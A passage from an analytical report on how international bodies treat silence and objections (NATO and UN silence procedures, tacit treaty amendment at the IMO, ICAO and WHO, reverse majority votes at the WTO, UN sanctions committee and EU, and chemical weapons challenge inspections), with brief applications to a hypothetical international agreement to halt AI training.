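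Each objection also made another more likely. The European diplomat warned The Hindu that the longer the process lasted, the greater the chance that someone would propose more troublesome language, for instance on human rights. UNA-UK (2020) later concluded that the six countries' objection had "held the door open for subsequent objections". In an ordinary vote, the remaining members could have easily passed the original text. But the declaration was meant to renew every member's commitment to the UN and would have meant much less if the United States, Britain and India had voted against it, so the delay had some benefit.

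### The EU's two written procedures

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states take decisions, has separate procedures for written voting and silence, both set out in Article 12 of its Rules of Procedure. In the ordinary written procedure, governments vote on an urgent matter by correspondence, normally after agreeing unanimously to do so. The measure needs as many votes as it would at a meeting, and a government that does not reply is not counted as voting in favour.

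In the simplified written procedure, silence does count as approval. The presidency, which rotates among the member states, sets a deadline according to the urgency of the matter, and the text takes effect unless a Council member objects. The Council may use this procedure for four purposes:

- replying to questions from members of the European Parliament
- appointing members of two advisory bodies, the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions
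- deciding to consult another institution when the EU treaties require it
- implementing the common foreign and security policy through COREU, a message network that links the foreign ministries

For replies and appointments, a committee of the member states' ambassadors examines the draft before the silence period begins. The Council has little to decide when a consultation is required. Of the four, only foreign policy is likely to cause serious disagreement.

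The effect of breaking silence depends on whether the body can vote afterwards. In the EU, a government that objects to an appointment to an advisory body can force the Council to discuss it, but ministers can then approve the appointment by a qualified majority. NATO has no vote to fall back on, and the General Assembly had none during the months of its pandemic procedure, so an objecting government could block a text for as long as it held out.

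### When silence counts as consent

A member's silence binds it only if an existing rule or established practice provides for this, the member has received the text and the deadline, and the deadline passes without a valid objection. At NATO, at the OSCE and in the General Assembly's pandemic procedure, members must object to a circulated text in writing. A telephone call to the chair or a critical statement to the press does not count.

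| Procedure | How it starts | Time to object | What an objection does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | The Secretary General or a committee chair circulates a draft | Set by the chair each time | The draft normally returns to the committee |
| OSCE | The chair suggests it at a meeting and no representative objects | Runs to an exact time announced at the meeting | The decision fails |
| UN General Assembly, 2020 | The president circulates a draft after consulting the General Committee | At least 72 hours | The president may refer the draft for more talks, but no vote is possible |
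| EU Council, simplified written procedure | The presidency starts it, for one of four purposes | Set by the presidency according to urgency | The text does not take effect by silence, but the Council can decide at a meeting |

In all four procedures the chair or president can influence the result through timing. If the deadline is short, ministries that have not finished consulting must either accept a text they have not fully examined or object as a precaution. A long deadline gives opponents time to find allies, which matters if governments dislike objecting alone. Only the pandemic procedure set a minimum period.

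### Whether silence saves time

Supporters of the NATO procedure can cite some quick decisions. During the Kosovo campaign, the council normally decided within 48 hours. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the allies took less than a day to invoke the mutual defence clause for the first time.

The silence procedure can explain only part of this. In 1999 the council often bypassed its subordinate committees, and it authorized Secretary General Javier Solana to start, suspend or end the first phase of the air strikes. Gallis adds that the allies had to approve each of three phases of targets, but not every target. The initial decision to go to war was slower. The allies postponed military action for several days while they sought agreement, and civilians were dying in Kosovo during the delay. Officials who took part told Gallis that the need for consensus outweighed the need for speed.

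The length of the silence period is also a misleading measure of speed, because most of the work comes earlier. Before NATO sent peacekeepers to Bosnia in the 1990s, a working group of officers from 18 countries spent eight months on a document about their deployment. The document then went to the Military Committee and on to the council, where the allies revised it again. If the council had then used a two-day silence period, the whole process would still have taken more than eight months.

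The procedure saves time on drafts that nobody opposes, since members don't have to meet. In the spring of 2020 the General Assembly would otherwise have adopted nothing, so 20 texts in seven weeks is a good record. The procedure appears not to save time on contested drafts. The anniversary declaration took almost three weeks, and the June draft on remote voting failed. Sommerer and colleagues found that organizations take more decisions in the long run when they move towards majority voting, which also suggests that a vote is quicker where members disagree, although their study did not examine silence procedures separately.

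Critics also object that silence procedures hide dissent. In late 2001, one ally stopped NATO from planning support for humanitarian relief in Afghanistan. Two years later, Michel revealed only that the ally was not the United States. Voters in the blocking country could hardly hold their government responsible for a refusal they did not know about. Dial (2022) argues in *To Protect the Pledge* that this secrecy also makes agreement more likely, because governments can give way without losing face.

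The procedure can also work openly, by letting a state put its doubts on record after it has let a text through. In the pandemic procedure, members could explain their position after a text had passed, and the president circulated any explanation that arrived within an hour of the deadline. The OSCE's formal reservations have a similar effect. These arrangements would not have helped Greece, which needed its consent to attract as little attention as possible.

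It is harder to determine whether silence favours large delegations. India claimed the opposite, and small states do have the same power to object as large ones, but to use it a mission has to read the draft, get instructions and reply in time. In the November debate, Myanmar complained that several remote votes at once would overburden small delegations, and Burundi said that technical problems had already prevented it from speaking in committees three times. Both were arguing against remote voting, but their difficulties would be at least as serious under a silence procedure, because a mission that misses the deadline has consented to the resolution, which is not true of one that misses a vote.

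Large states also have more to offer a government that is considering an objection. Dial considers it a benefit of the procedure that powerful members can make side deals, since secrecy lets both parties deny the trade. A small ally can also profit by threatening to break silence until it receives a concession. Edelman, Manning and Miller accuse Turkey and Hungary of seeking such concessions in return for letting Finland and Sweden join NATO. But the two governments had leverage because the treaty requires unanimity to admit new members, and abolishing the silence procedure would not have reduced it.

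In bodies that cannot put a blocked decision to a vote, such as NATO, every member keeps its veto, and only the political consequences of objecting discourage its use. In 2010, a group of experts advising NATO's Secretary General recommended keeping consensus for mutual defence, budgets, new missions and new members. On less important questions, they wanted allies to be able to register concerns without blocking the decision.

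## Treaty changes that bind states unless they object

Treaties on shipping, aviation and health use a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which a change to the treaty binds states after a set period unless they, or a stated number of them, object. These treaties don't let a single government block a change for everyone, as NATO's silence procedure does, because with more than a hundred parties, one would nearly always object.

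### Why the shipping treaties changed their default

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is responsible for more than 50 treaties and agreements. Ships and their equipment change quickly, so the treaties need to be amended often. Under the early ones, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted it. A government that took no further action therefore counted against an amendment, even one it had voted for.

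Amending a treaty became harder as it attracted more members. IMO's *Conventions* points out that it normally took more acceptances to amend a treaty than to bring it into force. If a treaty starts with 15 parties and grows to 90, for example, an amendment needs 60 acceptances. States adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea between 1966 and 1973, and none of them received enough acceptances to take effect.

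Marciniak (2022), in *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)*, dates the IMO's search for a remedy to 1971. In 1974 states replaced the safety convention with a new one that incorporated the stalled amendments. For most of the technical annexes, an amendment now counts as accepted two years after governments receive it, unless too many of them object. The IMO's safety committee can choose a different period of at least one year, and it writes the date into its resolution. One resolution, reproduced in the UK Government's *TS 7.2020 Amendments Int Conv SOLAS 1974* (2020), set 1 July 2019 as the date its amendments would count as accepted.

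Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, according to the IMO. The treaty on load lines, which limit how heavily a ship may be loaded, suggests that this speed owes more to counting silence as acceptance than to any greater willingness among governments to accept safety rules after 1974. In November 1975 the IMO's Assembly adopted an amendment to bring tacit acceptance into that treaty. The amendment itself needed positive acceptance, and i-law's *1975 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* lists it as not yet in force. Too few of the governments that had supported the change went on to accept it formally, although some may have lost interest once they found other ways to update the treaty.

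### How an amendment takes effect

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, illustrates the procedure. Its Annex VI, on air pollution, has 108 parties. After a committee approves and circulates a draft amendment, the parties vote on adoption, which needs two-thirds of those present and voting, not counting abstentions. The parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if at least one-third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party except those that objected. The IMO therefore expects the process to take 16 months from adoption.

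Suppose that 40 of the 108 parties vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 48 abstain or stay away. The amendment passes with exactly two-thirds of the votes cast. If two-thirds of all the parties, or 72 states, then had to accept it explicitly, the 40 supporters would need 32 of the 48 that had not taken a side. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment takes effect unless 36 states object, so the 20 opponents would need 16 more. If the 48 do nothing, the amendment fails when explicit acceptance is required but binds 88 states under tacit acceptance, assuming that all 20 opponents object.

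The exact wording of the objection threshold can also decide whether an amendment takes effect. MARPOL requires objections from "not less than" a third of the parties, whereas the safety convention, in LexisNexis' *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974*, requires "more than" a third. If all 108 parties voted and split 72 to 36, the amendment would pass, but under MARPOL's wording the 36 states that voted against it could still stop it by objecting. Under the safety convention's wording, they would need one more state to object.

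The tonnage test lets the few states with very large ship registers block an amendment, even though they are far fewer than the third of the parties otherwise needed. These states also have most of the ships that would have to comply with the amendment.

Drafters have tried to discourage objections. Under the 1975 load line text, other governments would not have to recognize an objector's certificates on matters the amendment covered, so its ships could have trouble in foreign ports. A government that only needed more time could instead exempt itself for up to a year, and others would still have to recognize its certificates.

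### Objections that free one state and objections that stop the change

Marciniak names the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation as the first multilateral treaty with tacit acceptance. Under Article 90, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of the contracting states (97 of 193) register disapproval. One state's disapproval has no effect by itself, but under Article 38 a state that finds a standard impracticable can notify ICAO that its own rules will differ.

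The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) can amend the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to the spread of disease. Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, amendments come into force for all members except those that reject them or enter reservations in time. However many members reject them, the amendments still take effect for the rest. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, and they took effect that September for the states that had not rejected them.

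This design prevents one government from holding up the others, but it works badly when the others need that government's cooperation. An outbreak can start in a country that has opted out of the reporting rules. A halt on AI training would have the same weakness if the state where the developer runs its computers could opt out by objecting, since that state has the strongest reason to object. The problem is smaller in shipping because ships have to call at other countries' ports, where inspectors can check them.

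### The test ban treaty's two-way default

In the procedures described so far, silence has always favoured the change. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, silence can also defeat a change. This applies to technical and administrative changes to the treaty's protocol and annexes. The Executive Council, a body of 51 states, examines each proposal and recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. Under Article VII(8), the parties are taken to have accepted either recommendation if none of them objects to it within 90 days.

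The council's recommendation therefore stands if no state objects. This suits questions that most governments have neither the staff nor the wish to study, because they can rely on the council and step in only when they disagree. If one state objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all the parties. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organization the treaty sets up, the conference must first defer a contested vote for 24 hours to seek consensus, and can then decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A single state can delay a technical change until the conference's next annual session but cannot veto it.

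The rule works only if the council can agree on a recommendation. Substantive decisions need two-thirds of all its members, or 34 votes. If 30 members want to adopt a change and 21 want to reject it, the council can recommend neither and the 90-day period never begins. Article VII(8) specifies no consequence for such a deadlock, so an AI agreement that copied the rule would have to add one. The procedure is untested because the treaty has not entered into force.

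| Rule | Effect of one objection | What stops the change for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Frees the objector | No number of objections |
| Chicago Convention, Article 90 | None by itself | Disapproval by a majority of the states |
| MARPOL Annex VI | Frees the objector | Objections from a third of the parties, or from parties with half the world's tonnage |
| Test ban treaty, Article VII(8), after a recommendation to adopt | Sends the proposal to the conference | Failure to win the conference's approval |

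### The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework

For about fifty years, states have used tacit acceptance to amend the shipping treaties, mostly without controversy. The procedure became controversial with the Net-Zero Framework, a draft addition to MARPOL Annex VI that would require large ships to cut the greenhouse gas emissions of their fuel. Ships that missed their targets would have to pay, in many cases into a new international fund. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft by a vote in April 2025 and planned to adopt it that October.

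Many states at the October session supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). BIMCO, an international shipping association, favours tacit acceptance because it gives shipowners a definite starting date. The draft contained fixed dates based on this procedure, including a first monitoring year beginning on 1 January 2028. With explicit acceptance, nobody could have known when or whether the framework would take effect, and some requirements might have come into force after they were supposed to apply.

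The states never voted on which procedure to use. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session, and King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping* reports that states voted 57 to 49 for a year's delay, with 29 abstaining or absent. The United States had campaigned against the framework, and the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the Trump administration threatened to retaliate against countries that supported it.

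The adjournment needed only a simple majority of the IMO members voting, while adoption needed two-thirds of the Annex VI parties voting. King & Spalding's figures cover 135 states, so at least 27 of them would have had no vote on adoption. Opponents also didn't have to contest acceptance, because the existing rules stay in place until states adopt an amendment, and the adjournment left them unchanged. Tacit acceptance favours an amendment only after adoption, so opponents have a strong reason to stop it before then.

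The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial amendments in the same package, including one on an emission control area in the north-east Atlantic. BIMCO called them "hostage" amendments and expected states to move them to the committee's next regular session.

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. It survived the spring session, where researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favour of building on it and 51 in favour of reopening it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. If all of these were Annex VI parties and voted along the same lines on adoption, the framework would fail, because 51 votes against would require 102 in favour. Even after adoption, 36 of the opponents could stop it by objecting. Tacit acceptance would have let the framework take effect without waiting for slow governments, but it could not overcome this much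 opposition.

The session that was supposed to adopt the framework did not resume in 2026. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the IMO gave the day reserved for that session to the regular committee. The talks ended on 4 December without a deal. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, adoption is now due in October 2027 at the earliest, and any replacement text would need approval in April. The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* reports that carbon pricing cannot begin before 2029.

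The committee did approve an outline of a compromise as the likely basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found that the outline would replace the two levels of emission targets with one, at least at first, and let companies invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund. The outline leaves the new targets blank. Tonga warned that it merely postponed the main arguments until the next session.

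### Whether silence is consent

A serious objection to tacit acceptance is that a government may stay silent because it agrees, because it has not read the text, or because its parliament is still debating. Azaria (2026), in *State silence in international law*, told government lawyers at the Council of Europe that silence has no legal meaning by itself. Anyone who wants to treat it as acceptance must show that the circumstances called for an objection, that the state knew or should have known about them and was able to react, and that a reasonable time had passed. The claim must also be clear enough to establish what the state accepted by not opposing it.

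Azaria was discussing how silence can change general international law, especially the law on the use of force, where no rule says in advance what silence means. Tacit acceptance meets her conditions much more easily because each government knows the text, the deadline and the effect of not replying, as it does in a silence procedure.

Defenders add that states agreed to this rule when they joined the treaty. A state that ratified MARPOL, for example, accepted its amendment procedure along with the rest of the treaty. Marciniak explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for making and changing treaties, states are normally expected to consent expressly, but a treaty may provide otherwise.

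That settles whether the procedure is lawful, but not how much a state agreed to. Marciniak warns that technical annexes can be important, and that their standards may cost money or touch on matters that national law reserves for parliament. A parliament that approved the treaty decades ago has not approved the latest amendment. The government can consult parliament during the objection period, but if the debate runs past the deadline, the state is bound unless the government has objected as a precaution.

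Some states argued that the Net-Zero Framework's compulsory payment scheme did not belong in MARPOL, so their earlier consent could not cover it. The IMO's legal staff advised that the parties could include such a scheme if they chose. If that is right, a two-thirds majority can in effect decide how far everyone's original consent extends. A state that disagrees can still object and stay outside the new rules, which protects it as long as it can bear the consequences.

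Small governments may struggle to object in time, as they may under a silence procedure, and Azaria cautions that courts have rarely accepted a state's explanation for its silence. Still, ten months to object is far longer than the 72-hour minimum in the General Assembly's pandemic procedure.

Positive acceptance, the older rule, has the same problem because it treats silence as refusal. Tacit acceptance may bind a few states that would have refused if they had paid attention, but they can prevent this by objecting in writing. Under the older rule, a government that wanted the safety amendments could do nothing when others failed to reply.

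## Votes needed to reject a proposal instead of to adopt it

Under tacit acceptance, a government can resist a change by sending a letter. A reverse vote is harder on opponents, who must gather enough votes against a proposal before a deadline or accept it along with everyone else. Some treaties included such a rule from the start, such as those covering chemical weapons inspections and seabed mining plans. Trade disputes, UN terrorism sanctions and EU economic policy are more instructive because members first used the ordinary rule and then reversed it.

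### Trade disputes before and after 1995

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. If one government accused another of breaking GATT rules, a panel of three or five experts could hear the case and write a report. The report had full legal force only if the member states adopted it by consensus, so the losing government, as a member, could block the ruling against itself.

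Losing governments used their power to block rulings less often than one might expect. *A Statistical Profile of GATT Dispute Settlement Cases* (Hudec, Kennedy and Sgarbossa, 1993) covers all 207 complaints made before 1990. Panels ruled on 80 of them. The members took up 63 of these rulings and affirmed 58. They never acted on the other 17, usually because the parties had settled. Even if all 17 count as failures, the members affirmed nearly three-quarters of the rulings.

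Hudec and colleagues know the outcome of 67 rulings against a defendant. In 60 of them, the complainant got at least part of what it wanted, although in eight of these the defendant dropped the measure for unrelated reasons. They suggest that a government may find it easier to lose a case than to settle it, because a government that loses can blame GATT law for an unpopular concession.

These figures overstate how well the old rule worked, since they leave out complaints that governments never filed. Complainants also withdrew or abandoned 55 cases without a ruling or a settlement. In nine of those, Hudec and colleagues judge that the complaint was valid and that the government gave up because it expected the procedure to fail. The threat of a block may have been enough to make these governments give up.

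By the early 1990s, losing governments were openly blocking rulings. In *More Disputes at GATT, Less Settled*, Raghavan (1993) reported that panels had circulated reports in 14 of the 28 disputes before them in the year from September 1992, and that members had adopted only one. The United States had blocked a ruling on its duties on Swedish steel pipes at eight meetings. Rulings from 1983 against European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta had come up 12 times. The Uruguay Round of trade talks, then in its last months, probably made things worse, because several governments had tied their compliance with earlier rulings to its outcome.

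The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, ended the requirement for consensus to adopt a panel report. Members now adopt a report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or they decide by consensus to reject it. *Judicial Lawmaking at the WTO* (2017) points out that this consensus would have to include the government that won the case. That government can therefore prevent a rejection simply by attending the meeting and objecting.

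Negotiators also reversed the voting rule for the steps before and after the ruling. A defendant can object to a panel, but an objection delays the panel by one meeting at most. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) records the EU objecting when Russia requested a panel. If the loser does not comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate unless all the members, including the winner, agree to refuse it.

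By the end of June 2003, members had adopted 89 panel and appeal reports under the new rule, and they have never rejected one. The sharp contrast with 1993 follows almost automatically from the rule, since a winner is unlikely to vote to reject a report in its favor. The record shows that losers could no longer block adoption, but not whether they complied more often than under GATT.

### How vacancies brought the loser's veto back

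Because the losing side could no longer block a badly reasoned report, negotiators gave it the right to appeal to the Appellate Body. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three of its members hear each case. WTO members fill vacancies by ordinary consensus, so one government can prevent an appointment.

The United States has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body since 2017, arguing that the body exceeded its powers and ignored its deadlines. Two terms expired in December 2019, leaving one member where the rules required at least three (Kerremans, 2022, *Divergence Across the Atlantic?*).

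WTO members may not consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is over. Nobody is there to hear appeals, so they never end. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing, and the reverse vote never takes place. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

In February 2026, the United States appealed a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear the case because the United States has blocked appointments to it. At the same meeting, it blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the vacancies (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). By 23 June, it had done so 98 times (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). The proposal has 130 sponsors among the WTO's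 166 members, so it would pass under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule.

The restored veto is stronger than the old one in one respect, because a member that loses a case now has to file only one appeal. Under GATT, the United States had to refuse the steel ruling in front of the other members each time it came up.

This also affects disputes in which nobody has appealed. In April 2026 the parties to one case asked for more time to talk before the report came up for adoption. The US trade representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) supported the request and noted that the members could later consider the report under the reverse vote unless either party appealed first. The winner of such a case has to negotiate knowing that the loser can still keep the ruling from being adopted by appealing.

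To get around the vacancies, the EU, China and others put into effect an interim arrangement in April 2020 under which they send appeals against each other to arbitrators. Gao dates its first award to December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Awards don't need to be adopted by WTO members, so nobody can block them at that stage. The arrangement binds only governments that have joined, and the United States has not.

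The system still works in part. Comerma (2026), who compiled a dataset of disputes against major powers, finds that governments continue to file and settle cases. Even a ruling that the loser can keep from becoming binding may help the winner, for instance by giving the loser's domestic critics an argument. But in EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), the EU complains that the WTO has not guaranteed access to a binding decision in two stages since 11 December 2019.

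The reverse vote may itself have encouraged the fight over appointments. Pauwelyn (2026) argues in *A framework for WTO reform* that as trade rules left governments fewer ways out, governments needed more political control over the system in return. A government that dislikes how judges read the treaty can no longer block individual rulings, so it has more reason to fight over who the judges are. This fits what the United States did, although the reverse vote had by then worked for more than twenty years.

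### Removing names from the UN's terrorism list

A committee of all 15 UN Security Council members keeps a list of people and organizations that it links to Al-Qaida or Islamic State (ISIL). Every state must freeze the assets of those listed and block their travel and access to arms. The committee decides by consensus, so originally a single member could keep someone on the list even if the other 14 wanted to remove them.

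Courts began to object, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no effective way to contest it. In response, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the sanctions list. At first the Ombudsperson could only set out the arguments, and removal still required consensus.

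In 2011 the Council adopted resolution 1989, which allowed the Ombudsperson to make recommendations and reversed the default when the recommendation was to remove a name. The sanctions would now end 60 days after the committee finished considering the report, unless all 15 members agreed to keep them. A single government that favoured removal could therefore prevent the committee from keeping the name.

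The resolution left opponents one way to keep a name on the list. If the committee did not agree, any member could have the question referred to the Security Council, and the sanctions would continue in the meantime. A permanent member could then veto the removal, but it would have to do so in the Council, where votes are on record. Under the old rule, it could refuse in a closed committee.

By 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases that went through the full process and had granted 71 of the requests (United Nations, 2024). According to an earlier United Nations report, written when 70 requests had been granted and 30 denied, the successful requests had removed 65 individuals and 28 entities from the list. The committee has since removed others, including one in June 2025 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, 2025).

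A success rate of about 70 per cent suggests that the review is more than a formality. It doesn't measure the effect of the reversed vote, because the totals go back to when the office opened, before the change, and nobody knows how many of the same requests would have won consensus anyway. The totals also don't show how often governments overturned a recommendation, since a denial may follow the Ombudsperson's advice to keep the name on the list.

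The reversal helps only people whom the Ombudsperson supports, so the Ombudsperson's judgement now matters more than that of most governments on the committee. It also depends on someone holding the post, which was vacant for almost a year after Catherine Marchi-Uhel left in August 2017. During a vacancy no new recommendation can start the 60 days, so petitioners stay on the list. This favours whoever wants the sanctions to continue, much as vacancies at the WTO favour a government that has lost a case.

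### Abstentions on EU anti-dumping duties

The EU can impose extra duties on goods that foreign companies dump, or sell in the EU for less than their normal value. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates the dumping and proposes the duties. Until 2004, definitive duties needed the votes of a simple majority of member states in the Council.

Many governments have no stake in a given product and abstain. According to the European Union regulation that changed the rule, abstentions in effect counted against a proposal and could defeat it. If seven of the EU's 15 governments at the time supported a duty, three opposed it and five abstained, the duty failed by one vote.

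Companies that wanted protection had reason to complain that a duty needed a simple majority to be adopted. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, took the Council to court after a proposed duty failed in May 2000. According to the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Koninklijke Philips Electronics NV v Council of the European Union* (2005), the proposal failed because it lacked that majority.

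Under the 2004 rule, a duty takes effect unless a simple majority rejects it within one month of the Commission's proposal. In the same example, the three opponents would need all five abstainers to join them. The European Union said the change would speed up decisions without altering the roles of the Commission and the Council. Their formal roles are the same, since the Commission still proposes duties and the Council still votes on them. But the Commission no longer has to persuade indifferent governments, so it can pass duties that would have failed before.

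Evenett and Vermulst (2004), in *The Falling Number of EU Anti-Dumping Actions*, noted that the EU's share of the world's anti-dumping cases had fallen since 1998. The economic boom of the late 1990s was one plausible explanation, and they suggested that the voting rule might also have contributed. They were writing in the month the rule changed, so they could not test whether the reversal brought the number of cases back up.

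*A Political-Economic Analysis of the Antidumping Procedure in the European Union* (Crombez and Vangerven, 2014) reaches a result much like Romer and Rosenthal's. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, the Commission proposes the duty it likes best among those that a simple majority prefers to no change. When members abstain instead of voting their preferences, a reverse vote widens the Commission's choice further, because the Commission only has to avoid duties that a majority will actually vote to reject.

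### Fines for excessive deficits

The Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's rules on national budgets, normally requires a country to keep its deficit below 3 per cent of its annual output. If a country does not, the Commission can recommend a series of steps that may end in a fine. Originally, the EU's finance ministers had to approve each step by qualified majority.

In November 2003 the Commission recommended tougher action against France and Germany, but the recommendations did not get the required majority. The ministers instead put both cases on hold. The Commission sued, and in 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled that decision. But it ruled that the ministers' failure to adopt the recommendations was not an act it could annul.

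Governments also interfered before anything came to a vote. Baerg and Hallerberg argue in *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact* that the member states together could change the Commission's reports on individual countries, and that powerful states were best at this. A country that secured a milder report might never face a vote on a fine.

In 2011, during the euro crisis, the EU reversed the vote on fines in a package of laws known as the Six-Pack. A fine counted as adopted unless ministers in the Council rejected it by qualified majority within ten days of the Commission's recommendation. Only euro countries could vote, and the accused country could not. Lawyers questioned whether an ordinary law could change the voting rule when the EU treaties gave the decision to the Council, an issue that *The Reverse Majority Voting under the 'Six Pack'* examines.

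Spain and Portugal were the first serious test. On 12 July 2016 the ministers found that neither country had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of annual output, or roughly €2 billion for Spain. Both governments asked for leniency, and on 27 July the Commission recommended fines of zero. The ministers let the recommendation stand in early August.

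Under the reverse vote, the Commission's recommendation stood unless a qualified majority rejected it, and the Commission recommended a fine of zero for Spain. A minister who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to get one. If the Commission had recommended a fine above zero, a small group of strict governments could have kept it in place. Rejecting it would have taken countries with 65 per cent of the voting countries' population, and Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Finland together had more than 35 per cent.

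Seikel (2016) argues that this apparently technical change moved power from the member states to the Commission. Sacher, a political scientist at the University of Luxembourg, points out that an earlier reform had already given the Commission some discretion in judging national budgets, which the Six-Pack left in place. After 2011 the Commission therefore decided largely by itself whether a country deserved a fine, and its decision was much harder to overturn.

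The change may also have made the Commission more cautious. Previously it could recommend a fine and leave ministers to take the blame for imposing or stopping it, but under the new rule it would almost certainly be responsible for the fine itself, and angry governments could retaliate in other negotiations. In May 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, explained its leniency towards France's budget by saying "because it is France".

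So in 2016 the Commission, rather than the ministers, blocked a fine, but it is less clear that reversing the voting rule changed the result. The ministers might well have refused a fine under the old rule too, since both countries had been through years of austerity and Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier.

### Where opponents go next

*A Comparative Analysis of Reverse Majority Voting* (Van Aken and Artige, 2013) groups trade disputes, anti-dumping duties and fiscal rules as uses of one voting method. These three cases and the UN's sanctions list differ mainly in what opponents can still do once they lose their usual power to block a proposal.

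| Decision | Old rule | New rule | Time limit | Where it can still stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO panel ruling | Consensus to adopt | Consensus to reject | 60 days from circulation | An appeal with nobody to hear it |
| Removal from the UN list, on the Ombudsperson's recommendation | Consensus to remove | Consensus to keep | 60 days after the committee considers the report | Referral to the Security Council, or a vacant post |
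| EU anti-dumping duty | Simple majority to impose | Simple majority to reject | One month from the proposal | The Commission does not propose a duty |
| EU deficit fine | Qualified majority to impose | Qualified majority to reject | Ten days from the recommendation | The Commission recommends no fine |

Reversing the voting rule should work best where proposals fail for lack of interest. The governments that abstained on anti-dumping duties weren't trying to stop them, so they had no reason to look for another way. But a government that faces a ruling against a major industry, or a fine of €2 billion, will look for a step that still needs somebody's active consent. At the WTO that step was an appointment, and in the EU it was the Commission's recommendation.

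The reversal also depends on someone being free and willing to make the proposal, so it does little if the proposer faces the same political pressure as the voters did. A trade panel has to answer the complaint before it, and the Ombudsperson has to report on each request that goes through the process. Neither can avoid a difficult case as easily as the Commission could in 2016, when it had the legal power to reduce a fine to zero.

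Drafters can close some of these gaps in advance. If Appellate Body members had stayed in office until their successors arrived, the American refusals to approve new members would not have disabled it in 2019. But under such a rule, governments that like the current judges could keep them by blocking every successor. A better remedy for rulings stuck on appeal would be to send a panel report to the reverse vote if no one has decided the appeal within a fixed period. A vacancy would then let the losing government delay the ruling but not block it. That government would also have less protection against a panel's legal errors, which negotiators created the appeal to correct.

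The council in the AI example could face the same problem under a rule that a halt stands unless 14 members reject it. If the agreement allowed a halt only after an expert panel had tested the system, and the council appointed the experts by consensus, one opponent could block every appointment. The panel would then have no members to run the test, and the reverse vote would never begin.

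## Inspection requests under the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban treaty both let any member request an inspection on another member's territory. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas one under the test ban treaty needs a vote in favour.

### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

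Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state that suspects another of a violation to request a challenge inspection of any site under the other's control. It sends the request to the council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing for the inspection while the council considers the request. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country.

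Under paragraph 17, the council can stop the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority, which is 31 of its 41 members. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. A member that merely thinks the inspection unwise has no legal ground for voting against it.

Asada, in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls this a "red light" formula. Members that abstain or stay away help the proposal stand, as in the reverse vote on a halt. He expects the debate to focus on whether the request is abusive, which leaves the accused state's friends to argue that it is. He concludes that an inspection would follow almost automatically once a state requests it.

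Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the council, only 39 of its 41 members can vote, but stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes. The inspection therefore goes ahead if nine members withhold their votes, compared with 11 if all 41 could vote. Excluding the accused state makes the inspection harder to stop because that state cannot vote against it.

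### The same opinions under both treaties

The test ban treaty's 51-member council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection request. Under paragraph 46 of Article IV, approval needs at least 30 votes in favour. If the council does not approve the inspection, preparations stop.

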